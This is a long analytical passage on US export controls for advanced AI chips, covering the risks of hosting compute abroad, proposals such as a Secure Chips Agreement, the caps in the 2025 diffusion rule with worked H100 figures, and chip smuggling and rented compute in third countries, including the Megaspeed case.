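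Insecure hosting is a problem of competence. When a company runs a frontier model in a foreign data centre, it has to store a copy of the weights there, which an intruder could steal. The think tank RAND has defined five levels of security for model weights. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company met even the third, which should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not the most capable states. The relevant control is a security standard for the data centre's building, staff and software. CSIS notes that the diffusion rule would have limited how fast data could leave a system holding protected weights, and allowed access only through narrow interfaces. A poorly secured data centre endangers the weights as much in Texas as in Malaysia, so keeping chips out of Malaysia protects them only if the alternative site is more secure.

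The fourth threat, leverage, would remain even if the host country were peaceful, honest and secure. If American companies put a large part of their computing in the Gulf, a Gulf government in an unrelated dispute could threaten to cut off the electricity, withdraw permits or seize the buildings. The White House fact sheet describes this concern as not "offshoring" a critical technology. The risk is real because the Emirates are among the most profitable places to build. The natural control is a cap on how much computing any one country hosts, whoever owns it. Under the diffusion rule, a trusted American company could place no more than 7 per cent of its computing power in a single middle state, which limited how much it could lose if that state shut the data centres down.

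Controls against one threat can make another worse. If an American cloud company runs a data centre abroad, it can screen customers and guard the model weights. According to the Carnegie Endowment, this is why officials wanted such companies as gatekeepers. But the host government then has power over the company's own computing. Selling the chips to a local firm reduces that exposure but gives up most of the oversight.

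### Chips as the new uranium

Several writers have compared AI chips to the materials for nuclear weapons. Both are hard to make, controlled by a few suppliers, and necessary for something dangerous. Not all of them conclude that the United States should refuse chips to states outside its alliances.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If a great power tries to use it to dominate the others, they expect its rivals to respond with sabotage, from cyber attacks on training runs to physical strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War nuclear doctrine of mutual assured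 destruction.

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats non-proliferation as a separate part of its plan, aimed mainly at terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track high-end chips as they track fissile material, license their sale, and use features built into the chips to check where they are. Developers would have to protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into the models. China could share the aim of keeping such systems from terrorists, much as Washington and Moscow both wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The paper therefore gives more support to tracking chips in middle states than to denying them to China, which its deterrence scheme assumes will be a strong competitor.

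Belfield's proposal depends more directly on withholding chips. It assumes that the main AI powers regulate frontier training at home, with risk assessments, security rules and independent tests. Those states would then have two reasons to object if another country allowed frontier training without such rules. An unsafe or stolen model could harm them wherever it was trained, and companies in that country would have an unfair advantage. Belfield calls such a country a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven, and asks why the states that make chips would supply it.

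The remedy would be a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the export of nuclear materials and equipment to states that don't accept international safeguards. An international agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and judge whether states complied. Members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to complying states, and a refused state could qualify later by changing its rules. Belfield argues that this could work because the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group oversees has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. A state couldn't evade the agreement for long by stockpiling, because chips go out of date quickly. The agreement would also leave nearly all chip trade unaffected,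 since only about one in 400,000 chips is a most advanced AI chip.

Belfield expects critics to object that a ban encourages smuggling, cheaper training methods and home-grown chipmaking. Countries such as the Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent being denied technology that others may have, as many states resent the nuclear treaty, and China might see the ban as a further provocation. Belfield answers that existing export controls already create all these problems, and that an agreement would at least show refused states how to gain access. This is a good answer to people who defend the current controls, but a weaker one to people who oppose those too. Belfield's scheme also moves the argument away from alignment, because a middle state with strict AI rules could qualify while a close ally with none could fail.

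Barnett makes a different case for caution, based on keeping options open. Governments don't need to decide now whether AI development should stop, but if they later decide that it should, they could enforce the decision only if they could find the world's AI chips, move them into monitored data centres, and show their rivals that none were missing. Each chip sold to an owner who can't or won't account for it makes that harder. Barnett rates losing track of existing hardware as difficult to reverse. A few uncooperative states might give way to diplomatic or economic pressure or to threats, but many such states with many chips probably would not.

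Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Barnett therefore argues for acting early, reasoning that precautions impose a relatively small burden and that governments may not recognise the point of no return until they have passed it. The claim about the burden is the weak point. If a middle state lost a hospital system or a university laboratory because it couldn't buy chips, it would suffer immediate harm to preserve an option that the major powers might never use.

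Barnett recommends milder measures than refusal, including chips that report their location, fewer direct sales to small buyers, and remote access as the normal way to use AI hardware. Remote access lets people everywhere use the chips while the hardware stays in a few large, visible data centres. This suits people who worry about losing track of hardware, who would rather a Malaysian company rented chips in Oregon than owned them in Johor. But those who worry mainly about China renting chips through third countries see it as a loophole to close. A policy could address both concerns by allowing rentals and checking the customers.

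### Ding's objection: adoption matters more than invention

The arguments so far assume that states gain a great deal from leading at the frontier. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding disputes this in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that the most important technologies are general-purpose ones, such as electricity or computers, which raise productivity only as they spread through many industries over decades. In his account, the state that gains most is the one that adopts such a technology most widely, whereas the common view is that a state rises by dominating a new industry early and collecting the profits. The best predictor of wide adoption, he argues, is a large supply of ordinary engineers who can put the technology to use.

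Ding draws the evidence from three industrial revolutions. Germany led the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook the other powers because its manufacturers widely adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts. In the 1980s, Japan seemed likely to overtake the United States because it was strong in consumer electronics and memory chips. It fell back partly because American firms adopted computing across more of their economy. In both cases, contemporaries who judged countries by their most prominent industries predicted the wrong leader.

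If AI follows this pattern, the contest to train the best model is partly a distraction. China could accept models six months behind the American ones, use them in its factories, hospitals and government offices, and gain more than a rival that led the field but adopted AI slowly. Ding and Allan Dafoe make a similar argument about military power in *Engines of Power* (2023). They expect AI, like electricity, to affect armed forces through many gradual changes that depend on a strong civilian industrial base. Horowitz also gives invention a modest role but puts more weight on how armed forces organise themselves.

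One good reply from defenders of denial is that adoption also takes compute. A country that wants AI in every office needs chips to run it, and serving customers already takes about half of OpenAI's capacity. CSIS judged in early 2025 that China still faced persistent shortages of compute for running and deploying models, even after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised the industry with the quality of its models. If Ding is right that power comes from adoption, withholding large numbers of chips could hurt a rival more than withholding the best model.

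This reply turns a measure against weapons and cyber attacks into a measure against another country's economic growth. The Biden administration disclaimed that aim. According to its fact sheet, the diffusion rule would stop countries of concern from training advanced AI but still permit general-purpose uses "from telecommunications to banking". A policy of slowing AI adoption in India or Brazil would be very hard to present as self-defence. It would also conflict with the administration's wish for the world's AI to run "on American rails", which requires other countries to adopt AI widely.

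The other reply is that Ding explains why great powers rise and decline, not how much damage a single state can do. North Korea could use AI to rob a bank without adopting it throughout its economy. AISI's evidence suggests that a small team with a strong model would be enough. Ding's history therefore weakens the case for denying compute to preserve a lead, but leaves the case for denying it to prevent harm mostly intact.

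### What a lead of months is worth

The lead that chip controls are supposed to protect may also be short. In 2026 AISI compared open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks and found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. Anyone can download these models, so a state that the United States refuses to supply can run models that are, on this measure, about half a year behind the frontier.

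A sceptic can reasonably object that a six-month lead in AI may never become a battlefield advantage, even if another six-month lead follows it. Few armed forces can buy a new system in that time, let alone retrain people to use it.

One reason a short delay matters is that models are improving quickly. Between April and December 2026, the best result on AISI's ranges went from 3 successes in 10 against a weakly defended network to 12 in 12 against a hardened one. At that pace, even a short delay separates systems with very different abilities, as Kimi K3's results in July show. AISI warns that its estimate of the gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps. If the old gap of 4 to 7 months holds, open models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, would appear between March and June 2027.

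Such a delay helps prevent harm if defenders use the better model to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equivalent. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reports that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand in one month. That is a considerable benefit from a few months' head start. But a repair protects only the organisations that install it, and many are slow to do so. The NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

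The gap in how many copies of a model states can run may also last longer than the gap in model quality. A state with few chips can download a model that was the best available several months earlier, but it can't run a million copies or test thousands of ideas for the next model. This shortage limits economic growth and research much more than espionage, where a few copies may be enough.

The boldest reply is that a lead of months could grow. Barnett points out that a model able to do AI research by itself could rapidly improve algorithms just by running, without another huge training run. The country with the most chips could then run the most artificial researchers and use their discoveries to build better ones. On that view, a six-month lead at the right moment might decide the contest. CSIS also thinks timing matters. If artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people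 across most intellectual work, is only two or three years away, Washington may find it acceptable to alienate the middle states. If Washington hopes to lead the world's AI industry over the long term, CSIS thinks alienating them may be self-defeating.

Even on the short timetable, the lead in question is over China, since almost no middle state trains models near the frontier. Refusing chips to Brazil or Malaysia can protect that lead only to the extent that those chips, or the models trained on them, would otherwise end up in Chinese hands.

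## How the 2025 diffusion rule rationed chips by country

The Biden administration tried to keep chips in middle states out of Chinese hands by limiting how many chips those states could have. Its diffusion rule of January 2025 is the fullest attempt any government has made to control the quantity of compute abroad. Earlier American controls had restricted who could buy advanced chips and what they could do with them. The diffusion rule also set a limit on the quantity each middle state could have. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply so that companies could study the rule and comment on it. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before that date.

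### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then exempted most trade with close allies. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule's text in an online collection of AI laws, lists 18 partners, which commentators call tier one. Twelve are European: Britain, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. The others are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. The exemption applied only if the buyer and its ultimate parent company were both based in the United States or one of these places, so a Brazilian bank would still have needed a licence for chips for a data centre in Frankfurt.

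Poland, the Baltic states, Greece and Portugal all belong to NATO, but the rule left them off the list. CSIS infers that Washington applied an unwritten test and wanted partners whose export controls and enforcement closely matched its own.

The embargoed states and Macau formed tier three, where BIS kept its presumption of denial. A summary by the law firm Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists Haiti, Lebanon and Zimbabwe among the tier's members, along with China and Russia.

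All other countries fell into tier two. The Brookings commentary *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) counts about 150 of them. The tier included Israel, Singapore and Switzerland as well as Yemen, and BIS gave every country in it the same basic allowance, so India's was no larger than Iceland's.

### The limits in H100s

BIS set the limits in TPP, and an H100 has a TPP of 15,832. A buyer outside the embargoed states could import up to 26,900,000 TPP in a calendar year without a licence:

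26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,699 H100s

BIS counted purchases by ultimate parent company, so a group could not increase its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. The White House fact sheet published with the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), put the overwhelming majority of chip orders in this category, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

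Larger orders needed a licence and counted against a national cap of 790,000,000 TPP:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

CSIS estimates that this many H100s would cost about $1.25 billion. The cap covered 2025 through 2027 as a whole, so a country that used it up in the first year would have had to wait until 2028 for more. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count. A government could double its cap by giving Washington assurances about export controls and the security of its technology.

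Small orders were exempt from the cap. Thirty unrelated companies in one country, each using its full exemption, could therefore have imported more chips in a year than the cap allowed in three years. But those chips would have been spread over thirty owners, and the exemption did not let one company pass its chips to another.

CSIS describes the caps as shrinking, because newer chips have a higher TPP and use up the allowance faster. It calculates that the national cap would allow about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 13,200 of the later GB300. The description is a little misleading, since 13,200 GB300s have the same total TPP as 50,000 H100s. The cap would have shrunk only relative to other countries' computing power as that grew.

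### Companies with advance approval

The largest allowances went to companies, which could apply to become "validated end users" and then import chips without a licence for each order.

Companies based in the United States or the 18 partners could seek a universal authorisation to build data centres anywhere outside the embargoed states. Holders had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in the United States and partner countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. An American cloud company with a million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 of them in middle states, with at most 70,000 in any one, so it would have needed at least four host countries to use its full allowance.

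These percentages were close to the existing distribution of capacity. According to CSIS, the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and together with its partners it had more than three-quarters. Individual companies could still have exceeded the limits. CSIS thought Oracle's plan to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia would probably take it over 7 per cent.

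A company from any country not under embargo could apply for a national authorisation, which covered data centres in one country. The ceiling rose in steps from about 40,000 H100s at the start of 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. A single approved company could therefore have ended up with more than six times its country's ordinary cap.

| Route into a middle state | Limit in TPP | In H100s | Counts against the national cap? |
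|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,699 | No |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–27 | 790 million | 49,900 | Yes |
| The same, after government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 | Yes |
| National authorisation, per company, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | No |
| National authorisation, per company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | No |
| Universal authorisation, per company | 7% of the company's own total | Varies | No |

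In return, approved companies had to accept many conditions. They had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data. Server rooms could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock, unless the site had an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Nobody who had worked for the government or armed forces of an embargoed state could enter unescorted. Companies had to end their dependence on Chinese AI chips and advanced networking equipment, and report their chips to BIS twice a year. National applicants also had to list their customers and show that they could check whether chips had left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers.

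### A buyer in São Paulo

A Brazilian-owned cloud company in São Paulo could have bought 1,500 H100s from an American supplier without any official's approval. The supplier would have asked the company to sign a statement that it would not pass the chips to a prohibited user and had not exhausted its yearly exemption. The supplier would have notified BIS before shipping, as the rule required for any shipment of at least 3,200,000 TPP (about 200 H100s), and sent BIS a copy of the statement within 30 days of the shipment.

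If the company had wanted 10,000 more chips, the supplier would have had to apply for a licence and attach a purchase order, which could be conditional on the licence being approved. The order would have used 158 million TPP, a fifth of Brazil's cap. If there was room under the cap, BIS would have approved the licence unless it found a reason to refuse. The licence would have covered only the quantity on the purchase order, and would normally have expired after one year instead of the usual four.

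If other Brazilian buyers already had licences for 45,000 H100s, however, only 4,900 would have been left. BIS promised an online dashboard showing how much of each cap remained, but the remainder could run out while two companies were still negotiating a contract. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* raises the question of how BIS would have chosen fairly between applicants when there weren't enough chips for all of them. It predicts that companies would have applied early with unfinished contracts to reserve chips under the cap, which would have made the count less accurate.

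Once the cap was full, BIS would have refused further licences. The São Paulo company could then have waited for Brazil's government to negotiate the higher cap, or applied for a national authorisation of its own. BIS confirmed in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that an approved company got its own allowance, regardless of how much of the national cap was left.

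Four federal departments would have reviewed that application. The company would have had to replace any prohibited Chinese network equipment, which many middle states use because it is cheap. It might also have needed its government's help, since one paragraph of the rule makes an arrangement between the two governments a condition of national authorisation, though another merely allows officials to seek assurances. BIS aimed to decide on complete universal applications within 30 days but set no such target for national ones.

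The delay could have mattered more than the refusal. CSIS notes that companies borrow heavily to build data centres and need paying customers quickly, so an owner with an empty building would probably have leased it to an American cloud company that already had approval. The São Paulo company might then have rented chips in its own city from Microsoft or Google.

### The control on model weights

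The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also controlled exports of model weights, because limits on chips would have achieved less if a company could train a model in Texas and send the weights to a buyer who could not have trained it. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) sets out this control, which applied to closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, about five times what OpenAI used for GPT-4. By default, BIS would have refused licences to send such weights to companies based outside the United States and its partners. The control also covered models trained abroad if the developer used chips that fell under American jurisdiction, as nearly all advanced chips do.

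Companies from the United States and partner countries could still store the weights in middle-state data centres that met the security conditions. Customers in those states could pay to use the models, and approved companies could rent out chips for inference. They could also fine-tune a controlled model there if this took no more than a quarter of the operations used in the original training.

The rule exempted open weights, however powerful the model. US export regulations generally don't cover published information, and a licence has little purpose once anyone can download the file. BIS also exempted closed models that were weaker than the best open one, even if their training had taken more than 10^26 operations, because a state refused those weights could download a better model.

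The threshold would therefore have risen each time a developer published a stronger open model. AISI found that open models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If the gap was the same on the general benchmarks that BIS intended to use, the control would have covered each new frontier model for only about half a year.

According to CSIS, another side effect was that the control gave developers in middle states a reason to favour open weights, because a developer could have avoided it by promising to publish its model. But the developer would probably have had to rent chips for such a large training run, and the cloud company could not have checked in advance that the developer would keep its promise. CSIS thought that many cloud companies would have turned such customers away.

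### What the caps were for

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in the BIS announcement that the rule would keep "frontier AI training infrastructure" in the United States and closely allied countries while helping American AI to spread. The caps served the first aim, and small orders, paid access to models and rented inference served the second.

The exemption was well below what frontier training required. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, 1,699 chips would take 690 days to perform 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent of that speed, a plausible rate for a large training run, they would take almost five years.

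The national cap was much less restrictive. With all 49,900 H100s in one cluster, the same run would take 23 days at peak speed, or about two months at 40 per cent of that. CSIS understood the aim as keeping middle states at least a generation behind the frontier, and it put the frontier at 10^26 operations. The cap could have done this only if the chips were divided between several owners or the frontier kept advancing. BIS seems to have recognised this problem for approved companies, since it explicitly barred them from training controlled models in middle states without permission.

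The caps would also have left fewer spare chips that could reach China. CSIS interprets them as an admission that American officials could not police every shipment and so preferred to reduce the total number shipped.

Some middle states would have gained, including those in the Gulf and parts of Central Asia, where buyers had needed a licence for any controlled chip. The rule would have let them buy up to 1,699 H100s a year without one. Countries with ambitious plans that had faced no such requirement would have lost most. CSIS expected Malaysia to be hit hardest. Its data-centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, with nearly half designed for advanced AI chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that, so the chips allowed under the national cap would have used about 70 megawatts. Filling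 the remaining space would have depended on approved companies.

### Scarcity, paperwork and China

Brookings argued that the United States was creating an artificial shortage of chips in 150 countries and appointing a few American companies to distribute what was left. Because the limit was 7 per cent for one country and 25 per cent for all middle states together, each company would concentrate on about three large markets, and smaller countries might get almost nothing. The chosen companies would raise prices and lobby to keep their privileges, and new competitors would struggle to enter the market.

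This account leaves out the small-order exemption and the national cap, both of which let local buyers obtain chips without going through an approved cloud company. The shortage would hardly have affected a university in Ghana. The criticism applies much more to a local cloud company that wanted to compete with Amazon or Microsoft, because they already had most of the required security procedures and the staff to deal with officials in Washington.

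Brookings also predicted that the rule would shrink the market for American chips and so weaken the companies that design them. That now looks doubtful in the short term. CNAS found in 2026 that American AI companies could not get enough chips, so Nvidia could probably have sold at home whatever it was not allowed to sell in Malaysia. The longer-term worry is that customers who were denied chips would build supply chains without American technology and draw closer to China, and this doesn't depend on whether chips are scarce this year.

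Nvidia attacked the rule on the day it was announced. Ned Finkle, its vice president for government affairs, called it a "200+ page regulatory morass", drafted in secret, that would do nothing for security. He also complained that it controlled technology already found in gaming PCs. That complaint conflicts with the rule's text, which included an exception letting exporters send chips not designed or marketed for data centres to any country outside the embargoed group, subject to the usual restrictions on users. The National, an Emirati newspaper, reported a better argument from a source at Nvidia, that the caps would make it harder for countries such as the Emirates to build computing capacity for health care and scientific research, which have nothing to do with frontier AI. Nvidia had an obvious commercial interest, but the H100s in a hospital are the same as those in a training cluster,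 and the cap covered both.

Officials answered the complaint about paperwork by pointing to the orders that would no longer need a licence. This was an improvement for a hospital in Riyadh, but it gave a hospital in São Paulo, which had not needed a licence before, a new form to sign.

Answering the complaint about China at a CSIS event the day after the announcement, Alan Estevez, who then headed BIS, said that Beijing had been trying to replace foreign technology since before the export controls, and that the controls only made this harder. This is a reasonable reply about China's own chip industry, but it doesn't address the Brookings prediction that customers in India or Brazil might turn to China because Washington had limited their orders.

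CSIS judged that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, since its chips were one to two generations behind and China would need most of them at home. It therefore expected middle-tier countries to accept the rule at first and become more dependent on American cloud companies, because moving data, retraining staff and rewriting software is expensive. CSIS expected this to last only while complying cost less than switching and other suppliers remained much worse. It suggested creating a higher category for middle-tier countries with large investments at risk, and revising the caps every year. These changes would have reduced resentment among middle-tier countries but weakened the caps.

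BIS might also have struggled to enforce the rule. It relied heavily on buyers to report how much they had already received under the small-order exemption. CSIS notes that a buyer that had used up its allowance could have asked another company to order for it, and the exporter would rarely have known. Such a false statement would have been illegal, but BIS would have had to find it among buyers in about 150 countries.

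### Withdrawal before the first day

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), Jeffrey Kessler, the new head of BIS, told its staff not to enforce it in the meantime. CSIS had predicted in February that the Trump administration would more likely than not embrace and expand the rule.

The official reasons for dropping the rule were that it would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with other countries, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports. Nvidia and Brookings had made essentially the same objections. These objections concern the harm the rule would do, and leave open whether a cap on chips would have kept frontier training in trusted countries or reduced smuggling. The Bureau of Industry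 and Security (BIS) issued new guidance on chip controls the same day and said that a replacement would follow, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The old text stayed in the regulations until November 2026, when BIS formally rescinded it and noted in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it had "never been enforced".

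No exporter ever had to comply with the rule, so both sides of the debate rely on forecasts. Nobody knows whether BIS could have kept an accurate count for 150 countries, how many companies would have accepted its security conditions, or whether fewer chips would have reached China. Events since 2025 also don't show whether caps drive customers towards Chinese technology, because no caps applied. Chinese models have still spread to several middle states, which suggests that such states have other reasons to use them, such as price and open weights.

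## Smuggled chips and rented computing in third countries

Because the diffusion rule never took effect, Malaysia, Thailand and many other middle states could keep importing as many chips as they could pay for. The main safeguard was that buyers from embargoed states needed a licence wherever they operated. Chinese companies have still reached American chips through diversion and remote access. In diversion, someone legally buys chips for use in, say, Malaysia, and the chips end up with a buyer in China who could not have obtained a licence. With remote access, the chips stay in Malaysia and the Chinese company rents time on them over a network.

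Diversion breaks American law but is hard to detect. Renting chips was generally legal until November 2026, so long as neither their owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China (Grunewald, 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*).

Controls on chip shipments don't cover renting, because nothing is shipped. When a Chinese company rents a server in Malaysia, the server stays where it is under the same owner, and only data crosses the border. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. Rogelberg (2026), in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, reports that Huang also called remote access "a feature of the last policy" and denied that it was a loophole. Nvidia profits from the arrangement, but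 Huang's account of the law as it stood is fair. His account is less fair about security, because an operator in Malaysia can cut off a tenant and Washington can put pressure on the operator, while nobody can do either with a chip already in Shanghai.

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, about 10 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in China, but that figure is based on where chips are located, so it excludes those that Chinese companies rent abroad, mostly in third countries. Rogelberg cites a forecast by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the largest Chinese cloud companies will double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029.

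### How many chips smugglers have moved

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by CSET, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Nobody can count such chips directly, so investigators look for records that conflict or orders that make no commercial sense. Each method detects a different part of the trade.

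Customs records are the most systematic source. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz's analysis for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap if exporters hid shipments that importers declared. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 95,000 chips at roughly $34,000 each, the average price that Grunewald's figures imply for one large Southeast Asian buyer.

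However, trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. Two customs services may classify the same machine differently, or one may record the port it passed through and the other the country where it was made. Some servers also contain no AI chips. Juniewicz therefore says only that the pattern is "consistent with" smuggling. The method covers a single route and would miss any shipment concealed at both ends.

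Electricity demand provides a rough check on individual buyers. Grunewald describes an unknown Bangkok firm, OBON, that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers made by the American company Super Micro. Running them would take more than 100 megawatts, a large share of the few hundred that all the data centres in Thailand have together. This is good evidence that something was wrong with the order, though it can't show where the servers went.

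*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, combines Chinese government records with corporate data and Southeast Asian trade data, and finds that restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach Chinese users, including universities. Grunewald adds the example of Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3. According to Chinese financing documents, a drone distributor bought banned Nvidia servers from an arm of an online drinks retailer and rents them to Moonshot AI inside China. Moonshot AI disputes this.

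The largest single claim has the weakest basis, coming from two people who know Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. They told the news site The Information that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of shipments, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. If all of those arrived in 2024 and 2025, they would make up more than half of the 450,000. Grunewald, who relays the claim, can't tell how much it overlaps with other known cases. These figures can't reliably be added together, because one server may appear in the Malaysian trade gap, in a court case and in a Chinese university's accounts.

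A total of 450,000 looks small compared with American holdings. The smallest of the five American developers that Epoch AI covers had access to about 600,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so two years of smuggling may have brought less computing power into all of China than that one company had. The smuggled chips are also scattered among many owners, which makes them less useful for a single large training run. But they matter a great deal to China. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 of Nvidia's H200s have entered the mainland since Washington began to allow those sales, less than a tenth of the estimated number smuggled in 2024 and 2025.

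### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company registered in Singapore, is suspected of diverting chips and helping Chinese companies avoid the licence requirement on purchases. In October 2023 the Commerce Department announced it would block sales of AI chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Three weeks later, a holding company belonging to Alice Huang transferred Megaspeed to a newly formed Singaporean company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud partner four days after the transfer. Chris McGuire, the think tank's specialist on China and technology, notes that Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centres, and that it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.

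Megaspeed then signed up Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, as its main customer and raised billions of dollars. Between 2023 and November 2025 it reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion. Suppliers shipped them without a licence because on paper the buyer was Singaporean. Grunewald notes that Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, and that *New York Times* reporters who visited the Singapore office in 2025 found two employees.

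If Megaspeed's real headquarters was in China, its suppliers needed a licence for every chip, even those that never left Malaysia. If it really was a Singaporean company, it could lawfully buy the chips and rent them to Alibaba, and it broke the rules only if some of them went to China.

American investigators have been looking into Megaspeed since 2024. The Commerce and Justice Departments set out the events in a joint statement, which ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) summarises. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list of companies it will not sell to, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's sites and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead. McGuire reports that chips continued to reach Megaspeed after June 2025 through other Nvidia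 customers. Singapore has separately investigated possible false declarations about servers shipped through the country to Malaysia.

The evidence for diversion rests largely on an audit. In late 2025 the US government asked Nvidia to find Megaspeed's chips, and Nvidia located about 86,000 of the 136,000. Nvidia told officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later announced that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, but it did not disclose how many were in the warehouses. Jensen Huang goes further and says that Nvidia counted every one. A rental company earns nothing from chips in a warehouse, so any stored there would need explaining, though they may have been awaiting installation.

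Prosecutors made their most definite accusation in an updated indictment on 8 December 2026, alleging that Megaspeed presents itself as a legitimate cloud business but also helps divert Nvidia technology to China (AP, *Nvidia chip diversion*, 2026). The new defendant is Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company that prosecutors link to both Megaspeed and the Chinese military. They accuse Shao of working with Megaspeed to finance server purchases and coordinate their shipment to China. Shao is believed to be in China.

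Prosecutors had already charged three other men in March over the alleged diversion of $2.5 billion of Nvidia technology. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty. Ruei-Tsang Chang, also linked to Super Micro, is a fugitive. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty in October, before prosecutors added their claims about Megaspeed, so his plea does not settle those claims. Super Micro says it is cooperating and that the alleged conduct violated its policies.

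Megaspeed denies smuggling and says its business is lawful. AP does not list the company among the defendants, and the indictment neither names Alice Huang nor accuses her of wrongdoing. American officials suspect her of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Jensen Huang has admitted a relationship with her, which is why an export-control inquiry became a national scandal. Attorney General Todd Blanche says the Justice Department has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law. No court has yet decided whether Megaspeed sent chips to China, how many, where its real headquarters was, or what Nvidia knew.

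McGuire regards the number as the most important of these unknowns because it would show how much the sales harmed American security. Senators repeatedly asked Jensen Huang how many chips had gone to Megaspeed and did not get a clear answer.

### The rule of November 2026

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of the gap for rented chips with a rule that bases the licence requirement on who will use them. A supplier anywhere in the world now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies headquartered in an embargoed state or Macau, or to their foreign subsidiaries. BIS reviews applications case by case, so a Chinese company could still rent a large cluster if BIS approved the supplier's licence, although McGuire describes the rule as a prohibition.

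The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 TPP, so in H100s:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

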